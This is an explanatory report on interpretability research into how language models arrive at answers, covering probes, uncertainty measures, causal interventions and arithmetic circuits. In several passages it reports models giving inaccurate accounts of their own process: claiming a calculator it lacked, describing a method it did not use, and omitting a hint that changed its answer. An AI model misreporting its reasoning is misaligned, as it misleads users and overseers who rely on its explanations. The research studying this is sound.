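# Internal signals that separate computed answers from improvised ones in language models

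## How a language model produces an answer, and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. After developers train it on a large amount of text, it can answer questions, do arithmetic and write out arguments. Similar-looking answers can come from very different processes inside the network. The model may work out an answer from the figures in the question, recall it from an association formed in training, or guess, giving an answer of the right type that it neither worked out nor recalled. Some AI researchers try to tell these cases apart by examining the network's internal activity while it answers.

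Two answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, show the difficulty. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it one problem that required the square root of 0.64 and another that required the cosine of 23423. Both times the model wrote out some working and reached a number. When the researchers traced the internal activity, they found that the model had reached the first answer by taking the square root of 64. In the second response, the model said it was using a calculator, but it had none, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers concluded that the number was probably a guess, but they could not be certain because their method captures only part of the network's activity. The model could, for instance, have favoured values near 1 and −1, where cosines tend to fall.

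A reader who has only the text cannot see this difference. Training on human writing teaches a model what worked solutions look like, and it can write something that looks like one without working out the answer. Fluency is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is sound, as Li, Ma and Wang note in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). Many models also write out their reasoning before the final answer, known as a chain of thought, but they produce that text in the same way as any other, so it may not show how the model reached the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one that estimates the sum and one that determines its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. In other tests, Anthropic planted hints to the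 answer in exam-style questions and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned them. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer after the hint, but its reasoning did not mention the hint.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, worried that people would take a model for a knowledgeable source because it writes so confidently. How a model produced an answer matters to a user even when the answer is right. If the model really can take square roots, the user has some reason to trust the next one, but a cosine it got right by luck gives no reason to trust the next. A real calculation can also contain a slip, so how the model produced an answer and whether the answer is true are separate questions. Most experiments have labels only for truth, because researchers can check an answer against a key but have no such key for the process that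 produced it.

### From a question to the next word

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. OPT-6.7b and LLAMA2-7b, the two models that Azaria and Mitchell studied, each have 32 layers and use 4,096 numbers per token.

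Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the process as a running total. Each token has a vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads that vector and adds to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens. At each position, it weights the current token and every earlier one by how well their vectors match, then adds in the weighted blend of those vectors. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) comes next and works on one token at a time. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common reading of the MLP as a kind of memory, in which each unit responds to a particular pattern in the vector by adding a vector of its own to the stream.

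To choose the next token, the model multiplies the final token's vector from the last layer by a matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one drawn in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. With random draws, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

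Softmax produces a full set of probabilities for any text, including text about which the model has learned nothing. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of an unfinished sentence about Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, that ends with "has a population of". A number has to come next, so the model will produce one even if the training data never contained the figure. They call this a "pure guess", and it looks the same on the page as a well-known population figure would.

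An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer and one token. Researchers study activations to look inside a model, and often search them for features, which are directions or units that respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or the naming of a capital city. Lindsey and colleagues used features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They trained a second network, with 30 million features, as a substitute for the original model's MLPs.

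### Probes, and how to score them

Researchers use this internal activity in three main ways. They train small classifiers on activations, they measure how uncertain the model is about its output, and they trace the path from question to answer and interfere with it.

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts something from it, such as whether the sentence that the model has just processed is false. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function:

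z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the activation, w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. A total of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a large positive total gives a probability close to 1. To train the probe, researchers collect activations from many labelled examples and adjust the probe's weights, but not the language model's, until p matches the labels as closely as possible.

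Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences about six subjects (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science). They made most of the false ones by replacing the correct value with one from another row of the same table, so that hydrogen's atomic number became 34. They recorded the language model's activations as it processed each sentence, then trained a classifier, somewhat more flexible than a linear probe, to tell true sentences from false ones. They trained it on five of the subjects and tested it on the sixth, which guards against a classifier that has learned only what true sentences about the training subjects look like.

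Papers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe for errors gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1.

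AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving all five scores would leave it unchanged. Accuracy depends on the cut-off for calling a sentence true, so it can be low even when the ranking is good. Azaria and Mitchell also tested their classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. With a cut-off of 0.5, the best layer gave 64% accuracy, because the classifier labelled almost anything plausible as true. Its AUROC was 0.76, which suggested that the ranking was better than the accuracy implied. When they used some of the sentences to find a better cut-off, about 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

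A high score shows that the activation contains the information in a form that a simple formula can extract, but not necessarily that the model uses it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then judge its own answers. A linear probe on the residual stream at the line break immediately after the answer predicted the model's judgment with an AUROC of 0.986. Probes also worked at several later tokens, but the information there had no causal effect on the judgment.

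A probe may also duplicate what anyone could learn from the output. Li and colleagues built an error detector from everything available without activations: the prompt, the text of the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. Adding activations raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on an open-ended recall task and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. Activations alone had done better on the recall task, where they added less, so a probe's own score is a bad guide to how much it adds. A probe also learns whatever separates the labelled groups. If the labels mark right and wrong answers, it may learn to recognise hard questions, and researchers would then learn little from it about how the model arrived at any particular answer.

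### Uncertainty measures and circuit tracing

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's uncertainty as the spread of its predictions for a given question. The simplest measure is the probability of the token the model picks. Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and group the answers by meaning, so that "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as one answer. These measures show how strongly the model favours an answer but not why, since a sound calculation, a well-learned fact and an ingrained mistake can all produce the same answer every time.

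Estimates of a model's uncertainty can differ depending on where researchers measure it. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On a mathematics question, its repeated answers agreed on the same wrong result, so a measure based on meaning registered little uncertainty, but the activation lay close to a direction associated with being uncertain. On an opinion question, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings that all expressed the same view, so they would have overstated the uncertainty.

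Circuit tracing maps the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying Texas, or through a direct association between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on that one prompt, and found that the model used both routes. Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin, and there was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

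The graph describes the stand-in network, and the original might work differently. To check, the researchers used a causal intervention, which means changing or blocking an internal activation to see whether the output changes. When they suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and switched on California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the answer depended on the intermediate step on this prompt, which no probe result could have shown.

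The method is slow and often fails. Anthropic estimated that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method is also much better at confirming a calculation than at ruling one out. In the cosine example, the missing calculation could in principle be in the part of the network that the graph does not cover.

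### The first results

The early findings date from 2022 and 2023 and come from models far weaker than today's. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. They had a model answer a question and then estimate the probability that its answer was true. Answers it rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. On trivia, the largest model did this with an AUROC of 0.864. With no further training, the same predictor scored 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.624 on school mathematics word problems and 0.606 on a test of completing passages. Kadavath and colleagues suspected that the predictor might be detecting how hard a question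 is for anyone, so they compared two models that had learned from different text. One gave an average score of 0.46 to questions that only it could answer and 0.41 to questions that only the other could, a small but real difference. A year later, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier separated true from false sentences on unfamiliar subjects with an average accuracy of 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLAMA2-7b. Prompting OPT-6.7b for a verdict, with a few examples, gave about 54%, where chance is 50%. This was good evidence that activations carry information about truth that the model's own verdicts do not reflect. It was not evidence about how answers originate, because the model was only reading sentences it had not written.

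## What it means for an answer to be computed, recalled or guessed

The origin of an answer is the internal process that produced it, whether or not the answer is true. Four origins cover most of the cases that researchers have tried to separate:

- A computed answer is one that the model derives from the inputs through intermediate quantities. The output causally depends on those quantities.
- A recalled answer comes from an association, stored in the model's weights, about the thing the question asks about.
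- A shortcut answer comes from a surface cue, such as the sound of a name or the wording of the question.
- A guess has the right type, such as a number or a city, but no relevant calculation or stored association lies behind it.

An answer is improvised when the model gives it without the calculation or retrieval that would justify it. Guesses, shortcuts and steps fitted to a result the model already favours are all improvised. An answer can also have more than one origin. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it partly computed the answer, by first identifying Texas, and partly recalled it.

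### Four hard cases

If a model has learned nothing about the population of Tiztoutine but happens to give the right figure, its answer is still a guess. Philosophers call such success epistemic luck, and *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the term to language models that act correctly but explain the action wrongly. The paper draws on Ernest Sosa's distinction between succeeding through competence and succeeding by luck. An answer's origin is a broader notion, because it applies to wrong answers as well.

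It can be hard to tell from the text whether a model miscalculated an answer or guessed it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed part of the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and gave it a word problem about three flocks of sheep. The original model had found flocks of 20, 80 and 160 and added them to get 260. The edited model wrote the same steps but gave the total as 220. If that total depended on the three numbers, the model computed the answer but made a mistake in the last step. If the model would have written 220 whatever the numbers were, it guessed the last step.

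An error in the working does not always make the answer wrong. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a solution that finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, when the question asks only for the absolute value of x. It distinguishes these harmless errors from "miracle steps", where the right expression suddenly follows invalid working. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), 24 solutions had a correct final answer and an error in the reasoning. Seven of these contained numerical or algebraic errors that did not affect the conclusion, and only two failed to give a valid argument for it. Both studies judged the written working, which may differ from what happened inside the model.

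The times table is harder to classify. A model that has stored 56 as the product of 7 and 8 recalls it. If it then adds 320 to 56 to work out 47 × 8, the final answer is computed, even though the model recalled one of the numbers it used. Researchers do not know how much of a model's arithmetic works like this. Merullo and colleagues removed the weights that the model used heavily when reciting memorised text. Afterwards the model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on factual questions without a source to consult and 66–74% on mathematics. They suggest that the model may have memorised the sums, or that precise calculation may need specialised weights that few other tasks use.

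Memorisation does have an exact definition, which *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates from earlier work. For a training example x:

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

If models trained with and without the line "7 × 8 = 56" do about equally well on 7 × 8, their success does not come from having seen that line. Making this comparison requires training many models. It also can't show how a model produced a particular answer, because it only measures the effect of a training example, and a model that has memorised a product might still calculate it sometimes.

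The last case comes from Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored a fact about the author, or it may have inferred the country from a Swedish-sounding name. The inference also uses stored knowledge, such as the association between "-ovich" and Slavic names that *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) notes a model may have learned. But an answer based on such an association is a shortcut, because the question is about a particular person. One check is to ask about an invented person with a similar name. If the model still answers "Sweden", the name alone is enough to produce the answer, although the model could have recalled the real fact for Lindgren.

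### Origin and correctness

Each of the four origins can lead to a right or a wrong answer.

| Origin | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computed | 36 + 59 = 95 | 36 + 59 = 85, after a missed carry |
| Recalled | Canberra as the capital of Australia | Sydney as the capital of Australia, from a strong but false association |
| Shortcut | Sweden for Astrid Lindgren, from her name | Sweden for someone with a Swedish name who was born in Chicago |
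| Guess | A town's population, right by chance | A town's population, wrong |

Most detectors are trained on labels that record only whether an answer is correct. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It recalls 60 of them and gets 54 right, and it guesses the other 40 and gets 10 right. A perfect error detector flags all 36 wrong answers. Used to detect guesses, it catches 30 of the 40, misses the 10 that were correct and wrongly flags six recalled answers. Its AUROC for guesses is 0.825, counting ties as half, although it responds only to errors. A perfect guess detector would likewise score about 0.84 at finding errors. Only the 10 correct guesses and the six incorrect recalled answers can be used to tell the two detectors apart, because they agree on the other 84.

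The overlap depends on the question format. With true-or-false questions, about half the guesses would be right, and the error detector's score for finding guesses would fall to 0.70. A detector could therefore seem to get worse at finding guesses when only the question format has changed.

A further problem is that real probes can predict errors from the question alone. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using its activations at the last token of the question. They then trained probes to predict the same model's correctness from a different model's activations. Across three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the other model's activations usually worked about as well, even though they cannot contain any record of how the first model produced its answer. The probes could succeed because the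 models tended to fail on the same questions. The models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On questions where they disagreed, a model's own activations gave a modest advantage on facts and none on mathematics.

The correctness labels can also be wrong. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared automatic labels with human judgments on 900 question-answer pairs. Labelling methods that checked whether an answer matched a reference text tended to mark true answers as false.

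### Labelling answers by origin

Saynova and colleagues made the first careful attempt to label answers by how a model produced them. Earlier researchers had studied 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and assumed it was recalling the facts. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of these prompts contained cues that could have supplied the answer, and that about 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised them. Their method, PRISM, sorts a model's completions by three criteria.

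The first is whether the model is completing a fact. The prompt must state part of a fact, and the completion must have the right type, such as a place name after "was born in".

The second is whether the prediction is confident. PRISM words the same query in several ways, such as "was born in" and "is originally from". A prediction counts as confident if it is among the model's three most likely completions for at least five wordings. If it appears for only one, PRISM treats it as unconfident.

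The third is whether the prediction depends on a surface cue. PRISM checks for three kinds: an overlap in spelling between the subject and the answer, a name that the model associates with a place, and a prompt that produces the same answer when "he" or "she" replaces the name. It also uses Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model has memorised the fact.

PRISM uses these criteria to define four scenarios, none of which covers computed answers. In generic language modelling, the model continues ordinary prose. In guesswork, it completes a fact without confidence. In heuristics recall, which this report calls a shortcut, it is confident because of a surface cue. In exact fact recall, it is confident and correct about a well-known subject, with no cue detected.

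To collect examples of shortcuts, Saynova and colleagues invented people, towns, bands and companies and checked that none matched an entry in the database Wikidata. GPT-2 XL said that "Hirashima Hideyoshi" was a Japanese citizen, apparently because of the name. It said that "Balo Windhair" was Canadian, an answer the prompt tended to produce for any subject. Neither person exists, so the model had no fact to recall.

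They then used causal tracing to see which parts of the model mattered in each scenario. This method first corrupts the model's representation of the subject, which makes the original prediction less likely. It then restores the original activation at one token and layer and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Repeating this across tokens and layers shows where the information supporting the prediction flows in the network.

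In GPT-2 XL, exact fact recall depended most on MLPs in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Generic language modelling and guesswork depended more on late layers at the last token of the prompt. Heuristics recall did not depend decisively on any single location. Results from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 supported the same conclusions. When the researchers mixed the three fact-completion scenarios in nearly equal parts, the average result looked like exact fact recall, although two thirds of the examples were something else. A study that averages over correct answers could therefore easily miss that some of them were guesses.

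A small neural network could also identify the scenario from the causal-tracing results. It was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 78% and 74% of the time for the two Llama models, compared with 25% by chance. This is evidence that the scenarios differ internally, but it does not show that the process alone causes the difference. The recalled facts were about popular subjects, the guesses about obscure ones, and the shortcuts about people and things that did not exist, so the classifier could have learned partly from how familiar the name was.

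The guesswork label is also looser than the strict definition of a guess. One of its examples is Llama 2 7B's completion of "Jean Trembley originated from" with "France". The correct answer in the dataset is Geneva, but the French-sounding name could well have prompted "France". Blocking attention to the subject reduced the probability of GPT-2 XL's guesses by about 40%, so many of them depended on something about the subject. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters miss some cues, such as GPT-2 XL's association of the fictional "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy.

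### Later labels and newer models

GPT-2 XL (2019) and Llama 2 (2023) are far weaker than current models. Later studies have used newer models, but many label only the wrong answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divided errors by how much they depended on the subject of the question, but counted every correct answer as recall, which would mislabel a lucky guess.

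In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by whether the model had the correct knowledge and how certain it was. To check the knowledge labels, they altered activations in a way that should help only if the model already has the fact. This reduced errors by up to 22% where they had judged the knowledge present and by less than 8% where they had judged it absent. They call a confident error made without the knowledge an "uninformed guess", whereas PRISM counts an answer as guesswork only if it tends to change when the question is reworded. The two studies' results about "guesses" therefore concern nearly opposite sets of answers.

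Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, check whether a model ever gives the right answer when they reword the question, change the instructions or change how the software picks tokens. If it does, they conclude that the model had access to the knowledge. If it never does and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The labels become fairly stable with about ten rewordings. But a single right answer is weak evidence of knowledge when the answer is easy to get by chance. Among the questions that the models sometimes got right, the median success rate over 30 rewordings was only 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model.

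Researchers outside the companies that make current commercial models usually have to study them through their behaviour. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the original passage up to the missing fact and checked whether it could supply the fact without reasoning. They then asked about the same fact in different wordings and in both directions, with and without reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts in the original passage, but without reasoning they could not reliably answer questions on roughly 25–33%. For a small group of facts, a model could not complete the passage but could answer questions after reasoning. Calderon and colleagues say that these answers might come from multi-step inference or from educated guessing, which the test cannot tell apart.

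Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, used invented names to measure the effect of stored knowledge in three current models. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave those people the names of 995 public figures, and asked the models to report only what the text supported. Other versions used control names, including names similar to the famous ones and unrelated invented names. When the text did not mention an occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the famous person's occupation 17 percentage points more often for the famous name than for an invented one. Of the unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the famous person, so they would have passed a fact-check even though the correct response was that the text gave no occupation. The comparison is good evidence of recall on average, but it does not identify which individual answers were recalled.

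### Two tests for a calculation

None of these labels identifies computed answers, which need separate tests. The simplest test is to change the operands and see whether the answer changes correctly. A model that computes the sum of 36 and 59 should give 96 when 59 becomes 60. It should also correctly add numbers that are unlikely to have appeared together in training.

A model with a memorised table would pass this test for every entry in the table, and a model that combines rough rules about the size and last digit of a sum could pass it over a wide range. The test can also miss a real calculation. For example, if the question asks for an absolute value, changing 5 to −5 should not change the answer. A model that makes the same mistake each time will give wrong answers that still change with the operands, so researchers should check how the answer changes as well as whether it is right.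 The model may also use a different process for the new question than it used for the original.

In the other test, researchers remove an intermediate quantity from inside the model and check whether it still answers correctly. If a model works out (2 + 3) × 4 by first finding 5, deleting its representation of 5 should prevent it from reaching 20. A wrong answer is hard to interpret, however, because the deletion may have destroyed something more general, such as the information that the answer should be a number. Losing that information would make a guess fail too.

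Replacing the quantity is more informative. Researchers can run the model on (6 + 1) × 4, copy the activation that seems to represent 7, and insert it while the model works on (2 + 3) × 4. If the model was using that quantity, it should now answer 28. This is an interchange intervention, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a general definition around such changes. A network L carries out an algorithm H if every relevant change i to the network satisfies:

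τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into values of the algorithm's variables. In the example, inserting the activation for 7 must have the same effect as setting the sum to 7 in the algorithm.

The definition needs to limit how complex the translation can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, almost any network can match any algorithm. In its experiments, flexible translations produced over 80% agreement between an algorithm and even untrained networks with random weights. Allowing only linear translations avoids this problem, but could miss a quantity that the network represents in a more complicated way.

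A model can also give the same answer after researchers disable parts it normally relies on for that answer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disable some attention heads, others become more important and partly make up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this repair is usually incomplete, so the most important parts still stand out, but researchers may misjudge borderline ones. One remedy, from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), is to disable the main circuit first and then test which remaining parts have become important.

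Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this is not repair. Some parts of the network constantly oppose a signal, and when researchers remove the signal, the opposition disappears with it. They varied the strength of such a signal in four open models that were judging statements true or false. For 68 of 81 later components, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

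contribution = baseline + slope × signal strength

Most of the slopes were negative, so those components pushed against the signal even in the intact model. On either account, an answer that stays the same after an intermediate quantity is deleted may still have depended on that quantity in normal use.

### The argument in five premises

The case for detecting improvised answers from a model's internal activity rests on five premises:

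1. Computed, recalled and improvised answers come from processes that differ inside the model.
2. The difference leaves a trace in the model's activity that researchers can read.
3. The readout tracks the process itself, and not a proxy such as the difficulty of the question, the familiarity of a name or the correctness of the answer.
4. The readout still works on tasks, languages and models other than those used to develop it.
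5. It works while the model is writing, early and cheaply enough for someone to act on the result.

How much the third premise matters depends on what the detector is for. A company that only wants its model to make fewer errors could use a detector that responds to difficult questions, as long as the detector keeps working. A user deciding whether to trust the model's next answer needs the third premise to be true.

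## What arithmetic looks like inside a model

Arithmetic is a good place to test whether answers come from different processes, because researchers know the correct answer and the quantities that could lead to it, and they can make thousands of similar problems by changing the numbers.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by several routes at once. Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature did, they recorded how strongly it responded to each of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

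On the route that estimates the size of the sum, features for the rough size of the two numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feature activates another for sums near 92.

On the route that finds the last digit, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92. The full graph also contains a route of intermediate precision.

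The features for pairs work like entries in a lookup table, and the model cannot do without some step of this kind. Whether a feature switches on depends on a weighted sum of its inputs. If its inputs describe the two operands separately, its response to a + b has the form:

g(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

The feature is active when g is above zero. It follows that:

g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

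Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each operand and responds when the total is positive. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the totals for the first two problems and the totals for the last two add up to the same number. No such feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the operands, so the model has to compute something intermediate first.

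Anthropic's researchers checked the graph by reversing features in the model. When they reversed "ends in 6", the last-digit route broke down but the size route stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The 8 would come from adding 9 to 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, so the exact digits deserve little weight. But the answer stayed in the nineties both times, which is good evidence that the routes are at least partly separate.

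### The model's own explanation

The model's own account includes none of this and describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers also traced the answer the model gave just before that explanation and found the same features as for the bare sum, so asking in ordinary English had not made the model switch to the school method.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to add through the adjustments training made to its weights, which did not have to produce the textbook method.

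A model's explanation of how it got an answer is therefore weak evidence of the answer's origin. In this case the explanation was wrong about the method but right that the model had calculated. If the model had guessed 95, it could have given the same explanation, since that is how people usually explain such a sum. Similarly, it mentioned a calculator it did not have while working out a cosine.

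### Many narrow rules

Researchers outside Anthropic have proposed two general accounts of how language models do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that models combine many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics". They studied the four basic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B.

Activation patching, an interchange intervention on one component at a time, showed which parts of each model mattered. The researchers replaced a component's output with its output from a different problem and measured how far the answer shifted. A few attention heads copied the operands and the operator to the final token, and MLPs in the middle and late layers then produced the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe could read the correct answer at the final token only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

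Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. For the problem 226 − 68, one important neuron was active whenever the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to even operands or to operands of a certain size. No single neuron picked out 158, but each pattern it matched raised its score slightly, and together these increases gave it the highest score.

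Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. That figure is generous, because they drew up the types after looking at the neurons and accepted a match when the overlap exceeded 60%. Their interventions are stronger evidence. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. On individual problems, switching off neurons from several of the rules that applied reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer left accuracy near zero at every stage of training they examined.

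### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activation for a number a is close to:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a matrix fitted to the activations. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock. On the circle with T = 10, the hand returns to its starting point every ten steps, so its position gives the last digit. With T = 2, its position shows whether the number is odd or even. The first entry, a, grows steadily, which stretches the circles into a helix.

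If a model stores numbers in this way, it can add them by rotation. To add 59 to 36 on the ten-step circle, it would start at 6 and turn the hand 59 steps, which leaves it at 5. On the hundred-step circle the hand would end at 95. A standard identity gives the new position from the old ones:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on very small networks. In GPT-J, they found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two operands to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers.

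Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserting the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for inserting the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no real effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. Deleting the helix from the activation hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole activation.

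The evidence for the rotation is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the models represent the operands and their sum as helices, but they could not isolate the step that combines the operand helices into the sum helix. The sum helix also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, even though Llama was by far the best at addition, with 98% of sums right against 80.5% for GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method.

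### Do the two accounts conflict?

Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and their accounts are mostly compatible because one describes how a model represents numbers and the other describes the neurons that respond to them. For example, a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 also responds to one position on the ten-step circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark described GPT-J's most important neurons with formulas that combine a linear part with waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the neurons with these formulas preserved roughly 75% of the performance.

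Some important features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, and do not fit a description in terms of waves or circles.

Researchers still disagree about how organised the process is. In the Clock algorithm, the model forms a representation of the whole sum and then reads the answer from it. In a bag of heuristics, each rule contributes separately to the answer, and the order does not matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to fall between the two. Almost none of its features represent the full answer until the last layers, as one would expect from a bag of heuristics, but the features build on one another in sequence. Different models may also have learned different methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that a single model could use the Clock alongside other methods, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified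 account of arithmetic as an open problem.

### Does a bundle of rules count as computing?

Nikankin and colleagues place their models somewhere between using a robust algorithm and memorising answers. Under this report's definition, an answer is computed if it depends on intermediate quantities.

The best evidence that rules of this kind can meet the definition comes from a task other than explicit addition. The feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also responds to some academic citations, including one where the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model wrote 1998. The last digit changed as it would if the model were adding 9 and 9, and there would be no reason for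 a year recalled from memory to change that way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama similarly reuses base-10 addition for concepts that run in cycles.

Deleting an intermediate quantity gives a less clear result. Removing one type of rule leaves most answers correct, because other rules support the same number. The answer depends on the rules jointly, so a researcher who removed them one at a time could wrongly conclude that none mattered much.

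There is also a case against calling this computing. An even first operand seems to be a surface cue, like a Swedish-sounding name, so an answer based on it would be a shortcut. The school method works for numbers of any length, but a set of rules works only where the rules are accurate enough. GPT-J gets almost a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. An estimate and a last digit identify a sum only if the estimate is within about five of the answer, and for two eight-digit numbers, finding an estimate that close would be nearly as hard as finding the sum.

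This objection is right about reliability but not, I would say, about origin.

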